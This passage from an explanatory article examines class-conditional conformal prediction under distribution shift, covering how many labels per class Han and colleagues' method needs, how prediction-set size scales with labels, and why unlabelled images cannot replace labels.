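Those low values are mostly noise. With so few labels, some classes get a cutoff that is too strict by chance, and the small test samples add more scatter. Even if calibration and test sketches came from the same distribution, the lowest coverage among 1,000 classes would be roughly 0.4 with ten labels and slightly above 0.5 with 15. The 0.75 in the table of repairs is harder to explain, since an even split of 50 sketches per class should give a minimum of about 0.56. Averaging over several splits before taking the minimum,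 or testing partly on calibration images, could explain the difference.

Han and colleagues, in July 2026, asked how many labels it takes to be confident that every class reaches the target at once. Their method leaves a total error probability of δ for the whole set of K classes. A class gets a finite cutoff only if its number of labels m satisfies

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ / (2K).

The left side is the chance that all m labelled scores fall below the cutoff the class needs. If they do, even the highest score would be too strict a cutoff. With α = 0.10, δ = 0.05 and 60 classes, m must be at least 74. With 1,000 classes, m must be at least 101, or 101,000 labels in total. ImageNet-Sketch has only about half that many images.

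This minimum is enough for a usable cutoff, but not for efficiently small prediction sets. In an experiment on recognising 60 human actions, Han and colleagues' sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class calibration when each class had 79 labels, and 2.25 times as large when each had 149. To bring every cutoff within ε of its ideal value, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to log K / ε², where K is the number of classes. Halving the permitted error therefore requires four times as many labels, while going from 60 classes to 1,000 requires only about 1.7 times as many per class.

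Labelling images as they arrive requires more labels if some classes are rare. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, Han and colleagues drew as many labels as would have been enough if divided equally among the classes. On average, 59 percent of the classes still had no finite cutoff.

Unlabelled images can't replace these labels in general. Suppose the new images include a group of unusual drawings that could be either violins or cellos. The violin class needs a loose cutoff if they are violins but not if they are cellos. The images look the same in both cases, so a method that must cover every class either way has to include "violin" in their prediction sets even when they are cellos. Han and colleagues prove that these larger sets are unavoidable when nothing is known about how the labels relate to the new images. A method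 can avoid them if the shift is known to have a simpler form, such as a change only in how common each class is.
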